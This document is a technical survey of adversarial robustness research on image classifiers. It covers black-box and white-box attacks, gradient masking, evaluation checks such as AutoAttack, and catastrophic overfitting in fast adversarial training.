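In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that newer attacks "substantially improve the transferability of adversarial examples". These attacks used momentum, altered inputs and gradients from skip connections. The note reported that IRv2adv-ens, their most robust ImageNet model, had 22% accuracy under such attacks. It also said that others had since scaled multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet, and that this method had superseded their results and was the best approach in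 both white-box and black-box settings.

According to the same note, ensemble training still improves robustness to these attacks. Wu and colleagues' figures support this, but the benefit is small. Their most effective three-source attack on each network fooled the ordinary Inception v3 on 93.1% of images and its ensemble-trained versions on 87.7% and 85.1%. For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training reduced the highest success rate from 88.3% to 77.8%. The comparison is rough because the researchers tried different combinations of attacks on the two groups and used 10 steps for the ordinary networks but 20 for the ensemble-trained ones.

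### Attackers who can query the model

An attacker who can submit images to a model and read its confidence scores can search for perturbations that fool it. Tramèr and colleagues had left such attacks for future work. Because the search uses the target's own outputs, it does not rely on transfer from another model or on the target's gradient at the original image.

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The attacker chooses the class that the model should predict, and the search proceeds as follows:

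1. It creates a small population of copies of the image, six in most experiments, each with different random noise within the budget.
2. It queries the model on every copy and scores each one by how strongly the model favours the chosen class over all the others.
3. It keeps the best copy and creates the rest of the next generation by mixing the pixel values of pairs of copies, choosing high-scoring ones more often.
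4. It adds random noise to some values, brings any that exceed the budget back to the limit, and repeats from step 2 until the model predicts the chosen class.

On ImageNet, the search works on a coarser grid of noise and enlarges it to fit the image, so each value changes several neighbouring pixels.

With a budget of 0.05 of the pixel range, about 13 levels, the attack made v3adv-ens4 predict a randomly chosen class on 95% of 100 images. The median successful attack took about 22,000 queries. The attack always succeeded on the ordinary Inception v3, with a median of about 11,000 queries, so ensemble training roughly doubled the number of queries needed but did not prevent the attack. An earlier query-based method, ZOO, succeeded on only 6% of the images against v3adv-ens4, with a median of about 3.6 million queries.

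Making a model give any wrong answer takes far fewer queries. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which tries to recover only the signs of the gradient. It starts with a pattern of plus and minus signs, adds ε times that pattern to the image and queries the model for the loss. It then flips all the signs and keeps the change if the loss does not fall. It repeats this for each half of the pattern, then for each quarter, and so on.

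If the loss is linear, each sign contributes to it independently, so the search eventually finds the same perturbation as FGSM. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 values, so this could take more than half a million queries. In practice SignHunter needs far fewer, because it can fool the model before it has found most of the signs.

SignHunter also avoids the gradient masking found in single-step adversarial training. Each query measures the loss after a full step of size ε, so a misleading slope close to the original image has no effect. For the masked model B from the one-dimensional example, the search would compare losses of 1.8 at δ = 1 and 0.2 at δ = −1, then choose δ = 1, the harmful direction that FGSM misses.

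Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked v3adv-ens4 at ε = 0.0625 of the pixel range, the same budget Tramèr and colleagues used. They measured error rates on 10,000 validation images.

| Attack on v3adv-ens4 | Top-1 error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.73% |
| Worst transferred attack from Tramèr and colleagues | 33.4% |
| SignHunter, 20 queries | 40.61% |
| SignHunter, 1,000 queries | 90.75% |

With 20 queries, an attacker can only test large blocks, each containing at least about a sixteenth of the image's values. These coarse patterns were still more effective than any of the 20 transferred attacks in the original evaluation. Limiting or monitoring queries might stop an attack that needs thousands of them, but 20 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Returning only the predicted class would hinder both methods more, because they rely on confidence scores.

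Multi-step adversarial training resisted SignHunter much better. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from a public challenge, at ε = 8 and with up to 5,000 queries per image. The network kept 47.16% accuracy, only slightly more than the 44.71% it kept under the strongest known white-box attack. In the ImageNet test, v3adv-ens4 had fallen to about 9% accuracy after up to 1,000 queries per image, though the dataset and budget were different.

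## How do these models fare against an attacker who has the weights?

An attacker who has the weights and can take several gradient steps defeats ensemble adversarial training almost as completely as ordinary training. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow compared five ways of training an ImageNet classifier, and four of them left it with less than 4% accuracy under attack. The fifth, their own method, seemed to keep 27.9% accuracy, but a longer attack later reduced a released model of this kind to 0.6%.

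### Five kinds of training under white-box attack

Kannan and colleagues used eight attacks. Four took a single gradient step, with or without a random step first, and four were iterative, with at most ten steps. Each attack targeted the least likely class or a random one, with a budget of up to 16/255. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the eight attacks.

| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
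|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Single-step adversarial | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD adversarial | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% |

The top-1 figures for ordinary and single-step training match the Iter-LL results from 2016, so the table may repeat them. If so, the comparison with PGD training is not quite fair, because the 2016 test used 20 steps. This hardly matters for the first three rows, where accuracy is close to zero anyway. Training on perturbations from other models made networks more resistant to transferred attacks but gave no useful protection once the attacker had the weights. Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only against black-box attacks, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* left their method out of its white-box case study.

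Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen wrong class, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. They did so because an untargeted attack may succeed merely by making the model confuse similar classes. Forcing the model to predict a random class is harder, so success is better evidence of a strong attack.

Targeted attacks are an easier test for a defence, because an untargeted attacker can use whichever of the 999 wrong classes is easiest to reach. A model that withstands targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones. The accuracies in the table count any misclassification as an error, even if the attack missed its chosen class, but they still likely overstate robustness to an attacker who would accept any error.

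### How logit pairing fell from 27.9% to 0.6%

Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to PGD training. For a clean image x and its attacked version x′, the loss is

J(x, y) + J(x′, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′))

where f gives the model's logits, D measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary adversarial training never tells the model that x′ resembles this particular x, only that both belong to the same class. The penalty supplies that information. It has a weakness, though. A harmless perturbation barely changes the logits, so the penalty is also small when the training attack is weak. A model can therefore reduce it by masking its gradient, just as it can reduce the loss in single-step training.

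*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested a residual network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At ε = 16/255, it reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

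To see why the attack needed so many steps, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, along the signed gradient and along a random pattern of plus and minus signs. The loss of the logit-pairing network was sometimes lower close to the image and "bumpier" than that of an ordinary network. An attack that follows the gradient over such a surface progresses slowly but eventually succeeds. Masking in v3adv had mostly sent the first step in a poor direction, whereas in this network it slowed an iterative attack, so a test that stopped too early would have overestimated the network's robustness.

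The result does not directly refute the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that that figure came from other models, which they had not released. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) adds that the tested network had learned to classify only clean examples, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended training on both clean and attacked ones.

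Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested both versions on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset based on ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images with targeted PGD at ε = 16, first with ten steps, then with 400 larger steps, and finally with 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points. In the last test, the model had to classify an image correctly under all 100 attacks.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
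|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing on clean examples (released model) | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half PGD | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half clean, half PGD, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| PGD only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| PGD only, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model looks the most robust of the five under a ten-step attack but is the least robust under the strongest attack. Its clean accuracy is high partly because it had already trained on the full ImageNet, but that does not explain why it lost almost nine-tenths of its apparent robustness while the PGD-only network lost about a third. Logit pairing added 4.1 points to the half-and-half recipe, but 0.2 points (two images in 1,000) to pure PGD training.

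The number of starting points mattered even more on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues trained a network with logit squeezing, a related method from the same paper that penalises large logits. Its accuracy was 70.6% under PGD with the usual settings, 39.0% with more and larger steps, and 5.0% when they tried 10,000 random starts for each digit. For some digits, only a few starting points led to a misclassification. So Mądry and colleagues' finding that PGD's final loss hardly depends on where it starts does not hold for this network.

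### Multi-step training at ImageNet scale

After PGD training had reached only 3.9% in 2018, it was reasonable to doubt whether multi-step adversarial training could work on ImageNet at all. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, settled the question within the year. Their recipe used much more computation:

- Before each weight update, PGD took 30 steps of one level each towards a random class, at ε = 16.
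- Every image in the batch was adversarial. In 80% of batches PGD started from a random point, and in the rest from the clean image.
- Each update used 4,096 images, spread over 128 graphics processors.
- Training ran for 110 passes through the data, which took about 52 hours for a 152-layer ResNet.

That network, with no other defence, kept 52.5% accuracy under a ten-step targeted attack at ε = 16. Xie and colleagues then lengthened the attack to 2,000 steps, which nobody had tried on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 39.2%, so the ten-step attack had overstated this network's robustness too. But accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, whereas the released logit-pairing network had lost all its accuracy by then.

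The paper's title refers to an addition to the network. Xie and colleagues noticed that a small perturbation of the image produces a great deal of apparent noise in a network's intermediate features, in places with no relevant content. They inserted four blocks that smooth the features by non-local means, which replaces the feature vector at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

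yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and C normalises the sum. A small learned layer then processes the result, and the block adds it to the original features to preserve useful detail. Accuracy rose to 55.7% under ten attack steps and 42.6% under 2,000. Blocks without the smoothing operation helped less, so the extra parameters were not the main cause of the gain.

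Denoising accounts for only about three points. Most of the improvement over 3.9% came from somewhere in the training set-up, but Xie and colleagues did not isolate the cause, since their networks also had a different architecture. One possible cause is that they trained without clean images. Kannan and colleagues had mixed clean and attacked images to protect clean accuracy, and on Tiny ImageNet the mixture gave 9.4% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 16.3% for PGD images alone. Another possible cause is the targeted attack that Kannan and colleagues used in training, which Engstrom and colleagues criticised because it does not maximise the loss on the true class. Mosbach and colleagues got better results with untargeted training. But the use of targeted attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues trained on them too.

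Training for robustness greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. The 152-layer ResNet classified 62.3% of clean images correctly after adversarial training, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. Denoising recovered three of the lost points. Single-step training had reduced the clean accuracy of Inception v3 by less than one point, which in hindsight looks like a sign of how little robustness the network had gained.

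Multi-step training was also more robust to transferred attacks. Xie and colleagues took five of the best attacks from the 2017 competition, doubled the maximum perturbation to ε = 32, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. The competition's winning defence scored 0.04%. The plain multi-step ResNet scored 43.1%, and the version with four denoising blocks scored 46.4%.

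### The best results since then

Most later figures are for a smaller budget, so they can't be compared directly with the ones above. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls untargeted attacks at ε = 4/255 the most common set-up for ImageNet. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses the same budget, as did *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) when it measured 17 classifiers from the leaderboard. The attacker can change each pixel value by only a quarter as much as in the experiments of 2016 to 2018, but can now aim for any wrong class.

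The leaderboard's standard attack is AutoAttack. It combines versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and Square, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the useful ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard. The most robust, a large transformer network called MeanSparse Swin-L, had 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.80% on clean images. On average, the 30 models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture. At the time of the review, July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench was from 2024.

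The 62.12% may be slightly too high. MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its features. According to RobustBench, it appeared to raise a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operator reduced that accuracy to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where accuracy appeared to rise from 42.67% to 44.78% but fell to 42.25% under the adapted attack.

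A model outside Bunzel's list did considerably better. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. To reduce computation, they first trained on small images with a single attack step, then briefly on full-size images with three steps. In a trial with a smaller network, two or three steps in the first stage instead of one made almost no difference to the final robustness.

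The table compares the old and new results. The fairest starting point is ε = 4, because the 2016 experiment included it.

| Model | Budget | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3adv (2016) | 16 | Iter-LL | 1.5% |
| ResNet-152, 30-step training (2018) | 16 | Targeted PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% |
| The same with denoising (2018) | 16 | Targeted PGD, 2,000 steps | 42.6% |
| v3adv (2016) | 4 | Iter-LL | 7.5% |
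| MeanSparse Swin-L (2024) | 4 | AutoAttack | 62.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' transformer (2024) | 4 | AutoAttack | 71.0% |

At ε = 4, accuracy has risen from 7.5% to 71.0%. The true improvement is probably larger, because AutoAttack is a much harder test than Iter-LL, which uses five steps at this budget. Larger networks and far more data contributed to the rise, as did better training.

### Checks that separate masking from robustness

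When a model keeps high accuracy under attack, the attack itself may have failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists signs of such a failure. Put as expectations for a sound evaluation, they are:

- Iterative attacks should do more harm than single-step ones. If they do less, they have probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- White-box attacks should do more harm than black-box ones.
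- With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every image, because the attacker can then replace the picture altogether.
- Raising the budget should raise the success rate.
- Where gradient-based attacks find nothing, trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should find nothing either.

Running PGD from several random starting points is another check for gradient masking. If the gradient is reliable throughout the perturbation budget, PGD should reach a similar loss from each start, so extra starts should add little to the attack.

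For v3adv, the outcome depends on the white-box attack. Step-LL fails nearly every check that the published results allow: transferred images caused more errors, accuracy barely changed as the perturbation budget grew, and adding a random first step more than doubled the error rate. Iter-LL passes the checks, since it caused far more errors than Step-LL or any of the transferred attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tried, and accuracy fell with every increase in the budget, nearly to zero.

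So the checks test an attack on a model, and test the model itself only indirectly. They show that the Step-LL result for v3adv was unreliable. A researcher who had used only Iter-LL would have seen no sign of masking, but would not have thought the model robust either. The first check alone would have missed the problem, because iterative attacks beat single-step ones on v3adv by a wide margin.

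Logit pairing reveals a gap in the list of checks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, the model kept 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack and 46.7% under black-box attack. White-box attacks should do more damage, so the model passed the check, but if it was as weak as the released models, its score was badly inflated. A longer attack would have been a better test. Adding steps and starting points only takes more computing time, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues against limiting an attacker to a few thousand iterations, since a model that takes longer to fool is no more robust. An evaluation should therefore add both until accuracy stops falling.

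Attacks that don't use the model's gradient can also overestimate its robustness. Mosbach and colleagues tested a logit-squeezing network on MNIST with SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from its values at nearby random points. The network kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, but only 5.0% under PGD with many starts. An attack can get stuck in local maxima of the loss whether it computes the slope or estimates it.

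Results for networks with sound gradients vary much less between attacks. For eleven of the classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. A gap of this size justifies reporting the stronger attack, but it does not change the overall assessment of a model.

### A masked model that passed AutoAttack

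AutoAttack became the standard test partly because it includes a black-box attack, which should catch models with misleading gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built models that it does not catch. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only that network, on PGD examples, for at most one pass through the data with a learning rate of about one millionth. The network therefore hardly altered the images, but it ruined the gradient. Its design would not normally do that, since every operation has a derivative and a skip connection carries the image straight through. Masking can therefore arise from training on multi-step attacks too.

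A single model of this kind clearly fails the checks. Black-box attacks lowered accuracy far more than PGD did, and the accuracy of models with the front end stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by its full range. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and picked one at random to answer each query. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, with an 18-layer ResNet as the classifier.

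| Attack | One model | Three models at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 starts | 88% | 89% |
| Square | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with a gradient estimated from queries | 5% | 64% |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | 0% | 3% |

Black-box attacks compare the model's output before and after a small change to the image. When the two outputs may come from different models, the attacker cannot tell whether the change to the image caused the difference. This is probably why randomness was such an effective defense, even though none of the three models was robust.

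The last row shows what an attacker who knows the design can do. Because the front end returns almost the same image it receives, the attacker can leave it out when computing the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced the general form of this technique, in which the attacker runs the whole model on the forward pass but replaces the component that obstructs the gradient with a simpler one on the backward pass.

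The most extreme result came from classifiers that had been adversarially trained at a small budget, ε = 2/255. With front ends and random selection, they kept 90.8% accuracy (± 2.5 points) under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. When Boytsov and colleagues computed perturbations on the classifiers without their front ends and applied them to the complete system, accuracy fell to 18.2%. Comparing white-box and black-box attacks barely revealed this weakness, because adding the black-box attack Square to the gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

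AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random defence and recommends a version that averages the gradient over several random draws. Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss, and they had used the averaging version together with Square to obtain the 90.8%. RobustBench avoids the problem by refusing random models. Without that rule, models with these front ends could have topped its ImageNet table. Three transformer classifiers with front ends and no adversarial training scored 63% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 on a sample of 200 images, while the best model on the leaderboard at the time scored 59.6%. The attack that bypassed the front ends reduced their score to 0%.

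## Can single-step training avoid gradient masking?

Single-step training can avoid gradient masking when the perturbation budget is small, but it often fails at larger budgets. An early attempt to fix this by adding a random step also failed. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from R+FGSM, their attack that takes a random step before the gradient step. After 100 passes through the data, the network correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

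### Starting anywhere in the budget

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got much better results by changing how the attack starts and how far it then moves. Their training attack is

δ = Clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x + δ₀, y)) )

where δ₀ is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel value from anywhere between −ε and ε, and Clip brings the total back within ε. With its two moves of ε/2, R+FGSM leaves each pixel value either unchanged or at the limit. The new attack can end anywhere in between.

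Wong and colleagues tested the two changes separately on MNIST at ε = 0.3, training ten networks for each combination. The table gives the average accuracy under attack and its standard deviation.

| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ±ε/2 (R+FGSM) | ε/2 | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| ±ε/2 | ε | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform within ±ε | ε/2 | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Uniform within ±ε | ε | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

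The uniform start accounted for most of the difference. Results with R+FGSM varied so much between runs that some networks must have become fairly robust while others failed. Tramèr and colleagues' 18.0% may therefore have been partly due to bad luck.

High accuracy under PGD does not rule out masking, so Wong and colleagues also calculated the exact robustness of small MNIST networks with mixed-integer linear programming, which does not rely on the gradient. At ε = 0.1, they proved that 96.8% of test digits were safe from attack for the network with single-step training and 96.7% for the one with PGD training. They had trained both networks at ε = 0.3, where the calculation was too large to finish.

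On CIFAR-10, the result depended heavily on the size of the gradient step. The networks in the table were trained at ε = 8 and tested with a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts.

| Start of training attack | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
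| Random | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random, training stopped early | 16 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

The main recipe did not need early stopping, which was a fix for the variants that failed. After each pass through the data, the trainer attacks one batch of training images with five-step PGD and stops if accuracy has suddenly dropped. Early stopping preserved much of the robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points.

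Wong and colleagues' single-step training reached 46.06%, compared with 50.69% for seven-step PGD training that they ran with the same modern speed-ups. Single-step training was 4.6 points less robust but took 12 minutes instead of 69. They describe their method as being as effective as PGD training, which is true if it is compared with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published.

### ImageNet at small budgets

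Wong and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training took 15 passes through the data and about 12 hours on four graphics cards. At ε = 2, the model had 60.90% accuracy on clean images and 43.43% under the same PGD attack. At ε = 4, it had 55.45% and 30.18%, while v3adv had only 7.5% accuracy at ε = 4 under Iter-LL, a much weaker attack.

The ResNet-50's gradient also seems to have been sound. With one random start instead of ten, PGD left 30.28% accuracy at ε = 4, so the other nine starts added almost no successful attacks.

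The random start was unnecessary at these budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same architecture on the same schedule with and without it, and measured accuracy under the same kind of attack.

| Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| FGSM with random start | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% |

Plain FGSM training worked at all three perturbation budgets on ImageNet, although it had left no robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. At ε = 6, FGSM training with a random start lost its robustness after about three passes through the ImageNet data, the opposite of what usually happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this reversal may be an accident of one run.

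*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) introduced an earlier method for reducing both label leaking and gradient masking. It adds random noise and aims each attack at the "most confusing" class, the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. Choosing that class requires the true label, so the perturbation still depends on it, unlike in Step-LL. The method normally takes one gradient step but takes two on ImageNet, so its ImageNet results do not show that one step is enough.

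Training with two steps can also fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks with two-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16. The networks' accuracy under attack averaged 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 14.00 points, so only some of the runs had failed.

### Did v3adv collapse, or was it never robust?

In the usual failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, a fairly robust network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD during training, even on its own training images. In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 8, this happened around the 23rd pass through the data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

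The end state resembles v3adv, which resisted single-step attacks and had almost no accuracy under Iter-LL. But a network can collapse only if it was first robust. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, counts a collapse only if accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one pass and then stays below 10% for three more, while accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%. Kurakin and colleagues' published results for iterative attacks come from networks that were already trained, so they are consistent with either a sudden collapse during training or a network that never became robust.

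Kurakin and colleagues trained with budgets of up to ε = 16, which is large enough to be a reason to suspect a collapse. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6, and a random start extended this to ε = 9. Gomes's Step-LL networks showed a similar limit, somewhere between ε = 8 and ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues also trained for 187 passes, and longer training gives a collapse more time to occur. On CIFAR-10, according to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th.

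Other details of the recipe suggest that v3adv may never have been robust. Adversarial images had less than a quarter of the weight in its loss, and training began with clean images only. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training succeeds at first because a network with random initial weights has a nearly straight loss around each image, which makes a single gradient step a good attack. Training on clean images may have curved v3adv's loss before the first adversarial images were added. On the fully trained Inception v3 without adversarial training, single-step and multi-step perturbations pointed in quite different directions.

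"Catastrophic overfitting" describes v3adv's final state reasonably well, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached that state. Repeating the 2016 recipe and running an iterative attack after every pass would settle the question, but no one has done this yet.

### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. If training only changes pixel values by 0 or ±ε, the network may become robust to those changes alone. Consistent with this, when the group attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the harmful perturbations tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the perturbation budget.

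Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD but forcing every pixel change to be exactly ±ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. A good multi-step attack therefore does not need variety in the size of the pixel changes.

They proposed that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. For an image with d pixel values, the typical Euclidean length of Wong and colleagues' perturbation is

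√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

FGSM's perturbation has length ε√d. With the recommended step α = 1.25ε, the formula gives a length of 0.89ε√d, about the same as an FGSM step of 7 levels when ε = 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained with an FGSM step of 7 and no random start. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a full FGSM step of 8. The formula is also consistent with Wong and colleagues' failure with a step of 16, where α = 2ε and the length is again ε√d.

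Length cannot explain the MNIST results, though. If we ignore the limits on valid pixel values, the same kind of calculation gives lengths of 0.71, 0.79, 0.66 and 0.82 times ε√d for the four rows of the MNIST table. The two methods that worked produce the shortest and longest perturbations. The variety of perturbations may matter on MNIST after all.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps training recover from a collapse, because the attack can still find a harmful direction after the gradient at the original image has become useless. The paper tested this by removing the random start and running PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while ordinary training with a random start collapsed permanently after around 15,000 batches.

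Whichever explanation is right, a random start does not remove the problem. At ε = 10 on CIFAR-10, networks trained with a random start had zero accuracy under PGD. At ε = 16, stopping training early kept accuracy at 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

### Keeping the gradient aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured masking directly. Their gradient alignment compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

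average of cos( ∇ₓJ(x, y), ∇ₓJ(x + η, y) ), with η uniform within ±ε

The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In the run that collapsed around the 23rd pass, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass.

A very small network can collapse in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single layer of four filters on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. One filter became an edge detector, which strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They could not trace the problem to particular filters in deep networks.

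Their remedy, GradAlign, adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the alignment falls. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 50-step PGD, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets and came within five points of PGD training. Under the stronger AutoAttack, its networks had accuracies of 44.54% and 20.56%. The PGD evaluation had therefore overstated their robustness, especially at ε = 16, but much of it was real. The penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as with plain FGSM and loses much of the time saved by taking a single step.

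The result at ε = 16 did not hold in a 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10 by Zhao and colleagues, where GradAlign collapsed in all three runs. The training set-ups differed, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that GradAlign does not prevent collapse when its penalty is too small.

### How training reaches the collapsed state

Tramèr and colleagues showed that a degenerate minimum exists, but gradient descent cannot optimize for a weaker FGSM attack, so something else must cause training to reach that minimum. Three papers from 2026 study what happens around the collapse.

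Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass. To see the change in more detail, Pan saved the network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout this period.

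Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level on these lines, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness on the lines that ended at collapsed weights. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapsed state and that training does not pull them back because the training loss hardly changes.

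If that is right, training can mask the gradient even when doing so doesn't lower the loss. But the loss may have been less flat than it looks. Pan's training protocol used label smoothing with a factor of 0.4, which prevents the loss on ten classes from falling below about 1.44. If the measured loss included smoothing and was around 2, for example, it could fall by only about 0.56 more, and a change of 7.5% would be more than a quarter of that. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the FGSM loss did fall during the collapse, while the PGD loss rose about tenfold.

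Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD drops. A different single-step method collapsed in two of four runs without resetting. With resetting, it collapsed in none of four runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Resetting did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifted too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias that pushed the weights in a consistent direction, but does not identify its source.

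Zhao and colleagues compare the class patterns in a collapsed network's FGSM perturbations to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a chosen answer. To test whether the collapse depends on these patterns, they added a penalty for perturbations that resemble the running average for their class. With the penalty, random-start training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16 ended with 21.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0.00% without it.

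This supports the idea that class patterns are involved in the collapse. However, the penalty as written depends on the signs of the gradient, and the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty needs a substitute derivative to affect the weights as intended. The backdoor account also describes a collapsed network better than it explains how the patterns first appear. One pass of training on clean images could restore normal training, but the collapse tended to return.

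Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, blame the fixed length of the attack step. They found that the accuracy of a collapsed network trained at ε = 8 depended on the size of the single-step attack. Accuracy stayed high with a step of 6 levels but fell sharply with a step of 2. This suggests how masking could develop without any incentive to weaken the attack. An ordinary weight update lowers the loss at the point the attack reaches. If that point is always the same distance from the image, the loss can fall there while staying high closer in, which bends the loss surface and eventually misdirects the gradient.

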